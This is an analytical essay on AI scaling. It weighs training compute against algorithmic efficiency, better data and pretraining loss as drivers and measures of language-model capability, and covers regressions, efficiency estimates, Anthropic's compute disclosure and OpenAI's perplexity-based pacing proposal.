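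The 32% is the share of the differences between models on the list that is due to compute. The 5th and 95th percentiles of compute are a factor of 1,321 apart, so if the spread is roughly bell-shaped, a typical pair of models differs by about a factor of ten. A tenfold difference in compute adds 0.79 in log-odds, which the other differences between models can easily outweigh. Compute should explain more of the gap between models that are further apart in compute. The two record holders, Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 from 2025, differ by a factor of about 5,000 according to the data, or 3.7 tenfold steps, each worth 0.79 in log-odds.

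The make-up of the list lowers the 32% further. Most entries come from a public leaderboard where anyone could submit a modified version of someone else's model, and 770 of the leaderboard's entries are versions of just 211 base models. Each version has the same training-token count as its base model, so compute cannot explain why two versions of the same base score differently, and the percentage depends partly on how many versions people uploaded. When Mertens and colleagues kept only the 122 models from major developers, compute explained 45%.

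The 88% depends on a choice too, because a share of a total changes with the point from which one starts counting. The published percentages come out correctly if one counts compute upwards from about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a tiny amount for a language model. Counting from 10²² instead, compute's share would be about 52% for Llama 2 70B and 81% for GPT-4.5. The change from one model to the other does not have this problem:

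| Source of the change from Llama 2 70B (30.2%) to GPT-4.5 (84.6%) | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| OpenAI's advantage over Meta | +0.3 |
| Features of the individual models | −1.3 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 |

On these figures, compute accounts for more than the entire improvement, and GPT-4.5 made rather poor use of what it had.

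### How firm the frontier result is

OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train GPT-4.5, so Mertens and colleagues use an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 190 times Epoch's figure for GPT-4. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, the contribution of compute would fall only from 2.9 to 2.1, which is still most of the total.

The slope is a bigger worry. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models at the median compute, the slope was 1.10 in the lower half and 0.47 in the upper half. The record holders are very large models, and at a slope of 0.47, a 5,000-fold increase in compute adds 1.7. In that version of the regression, shared progress and OpenAI's advantage over Meta together add 1.5. Compute would then be the largest single cause, but only slightly larger than those two combined. Each half has only 61 models, and errors in estimated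 compute make a slope look flatter than it is, so the right value for large models could well be between 0.47 and 1.10.

Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the outside estimates, which made DeepSeek V3 the best recent model. Its score is 1.8 above Llama 2 70B's in log-odds, and they attribute 1.5 of that to compute. (The components they print don't add up to their total, but the two scores imply 1.8.) They put DeepSeek V3's training compute at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches 6 × N × D if N includes all 671 billion parameters. But DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, and the usual method counts only those, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴. With that figure and the same slope, compute would contribute about 0.5 of the 1.8. A proper correction would recount every mixture-of-experts model in the data, which might change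 the slope. Until somebody does this, the repeated analysis offers little support for the claim that compute dominated.

Mertens and colleagues themselves give compute a much smaller role for small models. Among the major developers, the least compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training what was left to imitate the original. The 50-fold figure leaves out the original's compute, so in that respect it overstates the saving.

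The study supports claim (a), strongly for models with very different amounts of compute and weakly for models with similar amounts. It cannot establish (b), because the developer term controls for a rich company's other advantages only if they stay constant. Release dates pose a similar problem. For (c), the regression has a separate term for each period, so anyone using it to forecast 2027 has to guess the value of that year's term.

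The regression's data also end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues excluded these models because they had no figures for the compute the models use while answering. Adding the ten excluded models made frontier progress appear less dependent on scale, although scale remained the largest factor. The omission has become more important since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

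### Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, often much less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, attributes the statement to both Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who worked together on the 2020 scaling law. McCandlish added that people tend to overestimate how much compute Anthropic's models need. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that he later clarified that the figure includes post-training.

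According to 机器之心, Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, and says that total training compute therefore now reflects capability far less well than pretraining loss does. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, even if it did not limit the speed of its own research. This is compatible with his best-known result, the 2020 law that more compute predictably lowers loss. That law describes what happens when compute grows while the method stays the same, and Kaplan argued in 2026 that the method has changed.

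Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, released in the same week of early 2025, show that a model trained with much more compute may not score higher. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced. If the estimate of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5 is roughly right, OpenAI's model used at least 40 times as much compute. On Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140.5 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet could reason at length before answering. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out that Anthropic tested the two companies' models under different settings, so the 3.5-point lead means little. Still, training compute alone would have predicted a clear lead for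 GPT-4.5, and the scores don't show one.

The disclosure applies only to "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov, in a comment on the post by backslashN, guesses that the largest ones (Mythos, Fable and perhaps Opus 5.5) exceeded the limit. Compute could also have grown while staying below the limit. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 10²⁵ FLOP and a later model used 9 × 10²⁵, both statements would be true, and the increase would be worth about 0.75 in log-odds at the slope Mertens and colleagues found. Measuring how much of the progress came from sources other than compute would require figures for individual models.

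The training compute figure also covers only one training run. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because laboratories need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company's total compute might predict how capable its best model is fairly well, even if the compute used to train that model does not. The two could diverge as experiments take a growing share of the budget. Laws and most datasets use the compute of a single run because it is easier to define and can be tied to a particular model.

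None of this counts against (b), since neither Kaplan nor McCandlish suggests that a larger run with today's methods would fail to produce a better model. It does count against (c), at least over a year or two and between developers with different methods. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to help identify frontier models, and some models that advanced the frontier in 2026 fell below it. This could have happened without any developer trying to stay under the threshold, so it need not be a case of (d), in which people adjust their behaviour to the measure. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. This tenfold cut would help temporarily. If the compute needed for each level of capability fell by two-thirds every year, the lower threshold would be as outdated after about two years as the higher one is now.

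backslashN considers the disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements to monitor large computing clusters, because dangerous models may soon be trainable on clusters too small to be monitored. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require, and guesses that a model as good as the first Fable 5 would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP with the best current methods. That would require roughly 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at about 40% of their peak speed for 100 days, which would be hard to hide. At the same assumed rate of improvement, the requirement would fall to fewer than 10,000 chips after one year and about 3,200 after two.

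## Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

The assumption that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds every year comes from research on algorithmic efficiency, which is how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. "Effective compute" is a method's efficiency multiplied by the compute spent on it. Forecasters like this measure because a raw FLOP count doesn't measure how well developers use their compute. But the correction works only if a single number can describe how much better one method is than another.

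### Multiplying compute by efficiency

Suppose an old method needs 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain score, and a new method needs 2 × 10²⁴. The new method has an efficiency gain of 4. If a developer then uses it to train a larger model on 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

effective compute = 4 × (5 × 10²⁴) = 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The old method would need 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to produce an equally good model. Effective compute is always measured relative to some older method, much as economists give prices in the dollars of a particular year.

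Growth rates multiply too. If physical compute triples in a year and methods become four times as efficient, effective compute grows twelvefold.

The factor of 4 came from a comparison at one score, but the developer applied it to a larger model with a higher score. This tacitly assumes that the new method's advantage doesn't change with scale. If it does, the calculated answer is wrong.

### Estimates of the yearly saving

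*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains. In one of the first, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that matching AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network from 2012, took 44 times less compute in 2019 than it had seven years earlier, a gain of about 1.7 times a year.

In the best-known estimate for language models, Ho, Besiroglu and others (2024) compared hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed fell nearly threefold each year, and it fell 22,000-fold over the whole period.

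These figures are less exact than they look. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a summary of the work, reports that dozens of alternative statistical models fitted the data but gave widely varying rates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* quotes a range of 2 to 6 times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year, based on updated data. After four years, the compute needed would fall to a fifth of the original at the lower rate and to less than a ten-millionth at the higher rate.

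The 2024 analysis also assumed that all developers were equally efficient at any given date, although their efficiency differs a great deal. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that compute and efficiency tend to vary together in such data, and that correcting for this might cut the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

In December 2025, Ho and colleagues made a new estimate from the capability scores behind the ECI. They assumed that

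C = k × ln F + b

where C is a model's capability and F is its training compute. The value k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the method. They took k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models in one family share a recipe, and got an average of 0.168. They then found b for each frontier model by subtracting k × ln F from its capability. It rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

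exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Ho and colleagues give no single confidence interval for the estimate of 6. Their intervals for the separate families run from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

| Family used to find k | k | Compute saving per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 2–10× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1–10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7–50× |

The choice of family matters so much because k enters the calculation twice. When k is lower, compute accounts for less of the rise in capability and b accounts for more, and the formula then divides this larger b by the smaller k.

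Direct comparisons between earlier models and later ones that matched them with less compute gave even more scattered estimates of efficiency gains, from 2 to 400 times a year. This approach can mislead when the models are released close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Annualized, that is a gain of 5¹², or about 240 million times a year.

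Estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the models that reached each capability level with the least compute and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Catching up may be easier than advancing the frontier, since followers can learn from the leaders' methods and outputs. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed for modest scores fell by a factor of up to 8,000 in under three years, while the progress shared by all developers accounted for a factor of only 7.5.

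Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who led both the 2024 and 2025 studies, now guesses that the saving is about 10 times a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. That seems to fit the evidence. The saving is probably several-fold each year, but there is little support for a forecast that depends on whether it is 3 or 10 times.

### An innovation worth 1.1 times or 4 times

All these estimates treat efficiency as one number at any given date. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of how this can fail. A mixture-of-experts design saves a factor of only 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP, but a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. If the gain grows by the same proportion at each step, it looks like this:

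| Training compute (FLOP) | 10²⁰ | 10²¹ | 10²² | 10²³ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency gain over the old design | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.0 |

Suppose a developer adopts the design at 10²⁰ FLOP, then increases compute tenfold every year for five years and invents nothing else. The developer's efficiency rises by 29% a year compared with the old design, which an analyst might credit to a steady flow of discoveries even though there was only one. It doesn't rise at all compared with the new design. A small company that stays at 10²⁰ FLOP gets a 9% saving but none of the later gains.

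Effective compute, the amount the old design would need for the same performance, rises from 1.1 × 10²⁰ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of about 360,000. Physical compute grew by a factor of 100,000. The remaining factor of 3.6 looks like algorithmic progress, but the developer would not have got it without the extra compute. Effective compute still has a clear meaning here, but it no longer divides neatly into hardware and software.

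Real innovations appear to behave like this. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which were the leading design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, whereas a transformer can look back directly at any earlier token. The researchers trained small versions of both and found that the reducible loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for transformers. To match the improvement that a transformer gets from ten times the compute, an LSTM therefore needs

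10^(0.093 / 0.067) ≈ 24 times the compute

so the transformer's advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase. In the experiments themselves, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one.

The other large gain came from switching from Kaplan's advice on dividing compute between model size and training text to Hoffmann's. Gundlach and colleagues call this the Chinchilla rebalancing, after Hoffmann's model. The two recipes recommend nearly the same split at small scale, so the saving is almost nothing at 10¹⁹ FLOP. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, it grows to a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰, 3.4 at 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. These figures assume that developers had been following Kaplan's advice, which is not publicly known for many models.

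The other changes they tested, such as different activation functions (the simple curves a network applies between its layers), mostly saved less than a factor of 2 each, and the savings varied little with scale. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual savings, including the one from replacing LSTMs, predicts a factor of 21.7 at small scale, but the changes together saved only a factor of 7.9.

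Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has improved by a factor of roughly 3,400 since 2012 for a model of typical 2023 size, about 10²² FLOP. Moving from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the rebalancing for 3.7 and everything else for 2.6. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total might be only 20, less than the gain from better hardware over a decade.

The total depends on a long extrapolation from experiments whose largest model had 29 million parameters to runs roughly 100,000 times as large. When the researchers changed the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, the total ranged from about 500 to 36,000. LSTMs might also do better with the years of tuning that transformers have had. The finding that gains grow with scale seems much more reliable than any particular estimate of their size.

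### Measuring against last year's method

Davidson accepts that efficiency gains can depend on scale but thinks the distortion is small in practice, because AI companies probably compare each new method with a recent one. Suppose a company trains a model on 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another on 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The company calculates from its 2025 scaling curve that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so it reports a 3.3-fold gain. Some of that gain comes from the larger run. To remove that part, the company would train a model with the 2026 methods on only 10²⁵ FLOP and estimate how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match it. In Davidson's invented figures, they would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 2.5-fold gain.

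The distortion is limited because compute grew only threefold between the two measurements, which raises the apparent gain by just 13% in the mixture-of-experts table. Once the design is part of "last year's method", its growing advantage over the older design no longer counts as progress. The developer who scaled up tenfold each year would report a gain of 1.4 in the first year and none afterwards, instead of a total of 4.

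This is a good answer for companies that measure this way, though Davidson is guessing that they do. It doesn't work for estimates that compare models many years apart. Research would also still need compute. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. Others may only work well at large scale. A company that never ran large experiments would have trouble telling which ideas were worth keeping, however often it measured.

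### Better data or better models

A method includes the text a model learns from. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one publicly known recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They then trained models on combinations from different years, such as the 2019 recipe with the 2025 text or the 2025 recipe with the 2019 text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

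Patel and Han measured performance by the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Loss would have been an unfair measure because some texts are easier to predict than others. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of improvements in models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, and adding a separate effect for each accounted for 88% of the variation in scores.

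The small gain from models fits Gundlach and colleagues' results, even though they stress architecture. Patel and Han's earliest recipe was GPT-2's, which already used a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the largest architectural gain. Both studies suggest that changes to the transformer since then have saved little compute at small scale.

Patel and Han argue that the work on models still mattered, mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable. As models grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory, and much of the research went into solving these problems. Such an innovation might save no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP, where the old recipe works well enough, but be essential at 10²⁵ FLOP, where the old recipe fails. The efficiency gain is then undefined, because no amount of compute would let the old recipe match the new one.

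Improvements like these are also easy to count twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical company that uses its chips at 60% of their peak speed. It buys more chips, communication between them becomes a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40%. Clever programming then brings it back to 60%. The company might record this as a 1.5-fold efficiency gain, but the programming only allowed the new chips to work as well as the old ones. Multiplying that gain by the growth in chips would count the same progress twice.

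The advantage of better data may shrink with scale. Carefully chosen text helps a small model because it can't absorb much. A large model can learn from almost everything, and strict filtering may leave so little text that developers have to repeat it many times, which works less well than using more text of lower quality. A leading model can use tens of millions of times as much compute as the largest model in the grid, so the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 may not apply to it.

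### Cheaper models or stronger ones

Under the formula of Ho and colleagues, a developer whose methods become six times as efficient can use the same compute and gain about 0.3 units of capability, a little over a quarter of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. It can also use a sixth of the compute to reach the same capability as before, or do something in between. Because the same efficiency gain is consistent with all of these outcomes, it isn't enough on its own to predict how capable the next model will be.

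Some newer models outperform older ones that used as much or more training compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, though it is well short of OpenAI's best models. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it scored higher on the scale of Ho and colleagues (2.65 against 2.09).

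Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, reduces the compute needed for existing capability much more reliably than it creates new capability. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the training compute. By the usual definition, that is an efficiency gain of about 30 times. But a developer who spent BERT's full compute budget on imitating BERT could not expect a model as good as BERT's own recipe would produce with 30 times the compute, because there is a limit to what a model can learn by imitating BERT.

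A gain on one test may also fail to carry over to another. Nanochat, a program for training small language models, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, whereas training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a rough breakdown of the 600-fold saving:

600 = 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (software tuned to the hardware) × 8 (better data)

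GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and nanochat learned from educational text. Educational text prepares a model very well for a test of knowledge and reasoning, but it might help much less with predicting ordinary web text or writing a joke. The same may be true of the 2025 text in Patel and Han's grid, whose makers trained a filter to select documents that improve a model's performance. Neither result shows how much compute the better data would save on a long programming job.

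Cunningham and colleagues think such a gap could become large. They distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. Algorithmic efficiency might rise faster and faster because AI systems are good at optimising whatever a computer can check, while broad capabilities, which may depend on scarce data, improve much more slowly.

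Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, draws a sharper distinction. In his model of AI research, capability is the share of research tasks that an AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much it gets done on those tasks per unit of compute. Increasing efficiency is like hiring more researchers of the same kind. If no number of first-year students could do the work of one outstanding researcher, then no efficiency gain on the tasks an AI can do will make up for the ones it can't. The boundary depends partly on definitions, since Tadepalli counts writing better code with the same compute as efficiency, while most people would call it capability. His definition of efficiency also covers running models, not training them. But the main point applies to both, because using less compute on old tasks doesn't show that an AI can do new ones.

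### When the explanation contains the answer

Most estimates of efficiency are residuals. Researchers measure capability, subtract what they think compute contributed, and attribute the rest to better methods. Economists estimate technological progress similarly, as the growth in output that labour and capital don't explain.

This makes it easy to argue in a circle. Suppose a new model scores 0.3 units higher than an older one that used the same training compute. With k at 0.168, an analyst infers that methods became six times as efficient, so effective compute rose sixfold. If the analyst says the model is more capable because its effective compute rose sixfold, the explanation only repeats the score in different units. The analyst would infer the same sixfold rise if the developer had trained on the test questions or copied the outputs of a much larger model.

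The figures of Ho and colleagues show how convincing the circle can look. Training compute grows about 4.2 times a year, which should add 0.24 units of capability at the average k. Better methods add 0.30. The total of 0.54 is almost exactly the 0.55 units by which frontier models actually improve each year. But other values of k pass the same check:

| k | Added by compute per year | Added by better methods per year | Total |
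|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (LLaMA 3.1) | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 0.18 (LLaMA) | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 0.20 (LLaMA 2) | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.55 |

The totals agree because the contribution of better methods is defined as whatever compute doesn't explain, so their agreement is not evidence that any of the splits is right.

Cunningham and colleagues face a related problem when they estimate how much efficiency raises capability. They assume that capability depends only on efficiency multiplied by training compute, so that doubling either has the same effect. From data on compute and ECI scores, they estimate a gain of about 15 ECI points for every tenfold increase in compute, and they use the same figure for efficiency. Their figure is therefore not evidence that efficiency and capability move together, although they state the assumption openly and it may be roughly correct.

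Even a residual contains some information, because if two models used the same amount of training compute and one is clearly better, something else must explain the difference. To show that effective compute explains it, researchers would have to measure efficiency on one outcome and use it to predict another. For example, they might find that small models trained with a new method need a quarter of the compute to predict text equally well. They could then check whether a large model trained with the new method does as well on an unfamiliar programming test as one trained with the old method and four times the compute. Gundlach and colleagues, and Patel and Han, have done the first half of such a test by training models with old and new methods and measuring the compute saved.

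The second half requires large training runs and reliable compute figures, and Cunningham and colleagues note that outside estimates of compute have been uncertain for models released since 2024. AI companies probably already have much of the data needed, since they plot scaling curves for their old and new methods before committing to an expensive run. Davidson, like Cunningham and colleagues, has asked companies to publish more of these data.

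## Pretraining loss as a measure of intelligence

To calculate effective compute, an analyst has to estimate how efficient a method is, and these estimates vary enormously. Pretraining loss avoids that step, because a developer can measure it directly on the base model, the model at the end of pretraining. More compute, better text and better methods all lower the loss, so it reflects all three. Two base models with the same loss predict text equally well, even if one developer needed ten times as much compute as the other to reach it.

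This makes loss attractive to people who no longer trust compute as a measure of capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from METR who calls loss "directionally much better than just compute" because so much recent progress came from using compute more efficiently. But loss measures how well a base model predicts text, and a finished system does much more. In late 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in public about how much this difference matters.

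### Prediction and compression

If a model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is

−log₂ p bits

A token's loss is 0 bits if the model gave it a probability of 1, 1 bit if the probability was 1/2, and 3 bits if it was 1/8. The pretraining loss is the average of these losses over all the tokens in a test text. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of that average, so a loss of 3 bits is a perplexity of 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time.

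Frederick Jelinek and colleagues at IBM introduced perplexity in 1977 to measure how hard a speech recognition task was, according to 字母榜's *困惑度，为什么成了衡量RSI进度的“度量衡”？* (2026). At the time, researchers judged this by vocabulary size. Jelinek's group pointed out that a thousand words are much easier to recognise if some of them nearly always follow certain others.

AI developers usually calculate loss with natural logarithms, which give it in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. If OpenAI does the same, its published loss of 0.99 for GPT-3.5 is 1.43 bits per token, which is equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens.

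Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well. Suppose a sender and a receiver have identical copies of a model. Both copies give the same probabilities for each next token, so they can use short codes for likely tokens and long codes for unlikely ones. A token with a probability of 1/8 gets a 3-bit code. Standard coding methods can handle fractions of a bit, so the whole message takes almost exactly as many bits as the model's total loss on it, measured in bits. A thousand tokens of OpenAI's test text would take about 1,430 bits with GPT-3.5 and 1,100 with GPT-6.2 Astra, whose loss is 0.761 nats per token. The equivalence also holds in reverse, since any code that uses 3 bits for a token implicitly gives it a probability of 1/8.

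The argument that compression requires intelligence predates language models. A text can be compressed only to the extent that it has patterns, and some patterns are hard to find without understanding the subject. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, gives the example of a detective novel that names the murderer on the last page. To predict that name well, a model has to follow the plot and weigh the clues.

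However, the name contributes very little to the average. If the novel has 100,000 tokens with an average loss of 3 bits, the total is 300,000 bits. Becoming certain of the name, after considering eight suspects equally likely, reduces that total by 3 bits, or 0.001%. A model could reduce it far more by learning how the author uses commas. The example makes it plausible that a perfect predictor would understand the plot, but it doesn't show that a small improvement in prediction reflects a better understanding of it.

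Pretraining loss also measures only prediction, but an agent has to choose actions. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, uses its predictions to do this. A model that perfectly predicted the games of weak chess players would give high probabilities to their blunders, and it would need further training or instruction to use its knowledge of chess to win.

### Whose text, and whose tokens

A loss figure means little unless we know what text it was measured on. OpenAI tests its models on its own source code. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model of that name, quotes OpenAI staff saying that the code is a good test because they know it "is not out there", so a model cannot have memorised it. They joke that a model is its "monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single repository for all of a company's code).

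Anthropic also tests on its own code, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains, so only the trends are comparable between the companies. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, but one company's code may be more repetitive than the other's, so Fable isn't necessarily three times as good at prediction.

Loss per token also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000 nats each. One splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, because its vocabulary has longer tokens. Their losses per token are 1.00 and 1.11, so the second model looks worse. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would give both models the same score. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for the new vocabulary it introduced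 with GPT-4o. If they don't, and the new tokens are longer, the figures understate the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

### Pachocki's case

Pachocki argues that most modern AI techniques, though they seem separate, harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. If so, the quality of the compressor should largely determine what developers can build on it.

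The next premise is that loss measures this quality better than the alternatives. It summarises broad ability in one number and doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, agrees that loss has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which might give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports Pachocki's claim that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, does not lower its perplexity. A low loss therefore reflects something that a model can't gain by reasoning for longer.

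The evidence for the link to ability is historical. OpenAI had kept its losses private, and Pachocki published them back to GPT-3.5:

| OpenAI model | Loss (nats per token) | Bits per token | Equivalent number of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 1.43 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 1.31 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 1.30 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 1.26 | 2.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 1.10 | 2.1 |
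| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 1.06 | 2.1 |

KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that Pachocki matches these values to abilities, starting with fluent conversation at GPT-3.5's level. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

The losses fell much faster in 2026, and Pachocki's last premise is that a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. If AI systems come to do the research themselves, the loss might fall faster than people's understanding of the models improves. He therefore proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross them until they reach a definite milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.

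Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four problems that Pachocki himself raises: losses are hard to compare between companies, they don't correspond to particular dangers, they miss advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go. They think a third party could fairly easily solve the comparison problem by making a shared test text. The unknown minimum seems harder to deal with. On OpenAI's code, going from 0.76 to 0.69 removes about a quarter of the avoidable loss if the best possible loss is 0.50, but nearly two-thirds if it is 0.65.

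### The bend in OpenAI's curve

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two joined straight lines to the loss values OpenAI published for 13 models, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The second line covers less than a year, so its slope is uncertain. 机器之心 gives METR's range for the speed-up as about 4 to 10 times.

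*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an explanation of OpenAI's recent progress that doesn't assume AI has begun to accelerate AI research. OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Then, in about March 2026, it produced a model known as Spud, which OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research, and then trained several larger models in quick succession with compute it already had. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly right, but considers it the default explanation unless another fits the evidence better.

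A general acceleration of AI research should also appear in Anthropic's figures, so they offer a rough check. The values in 机器之心's article suggest a milder change than the sharp downward turn it describes in Anthropic's curve in 2026. From Claude 1 in March 2023 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, the loss fell from 0.313 to 0.250, or about 0.020 a year. By November, Anthropic's best unreleased model had reached 0.225, a rate of about 0.043 a year. This is about double the earlier rate, well short of seven times. With so few models the evidence is weak, but it favours an explanation specific to OpenAI.

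The bend could also be partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects this, and doubts it himself, but notes OpenAI's admission that the test text is small. OpenAI tests every model on the same text, so the test can't have become easier, but Ord suggests in another comment that the text models train on could have become more like it. The test text is all code, and recent models train more heavily on code, so their losses might fall faster on code than on other text. Ivanov responds to Ord in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, finding that open models' losses on code, web pages and miscellaneous text correlate strongly. This eases the concern about code in general, but doesn't show whether OpenAI's curve would bend as sharply on another text.

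Whatever caused the bend, capability didn't follow the same trend as loss. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over that period, the models' ECI scores rose from about 126 to 152, according to the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at the time. When the loss started to fall quickly in 2026, METR found no comparable acceleration in the ECI, as 机器之心 reports.

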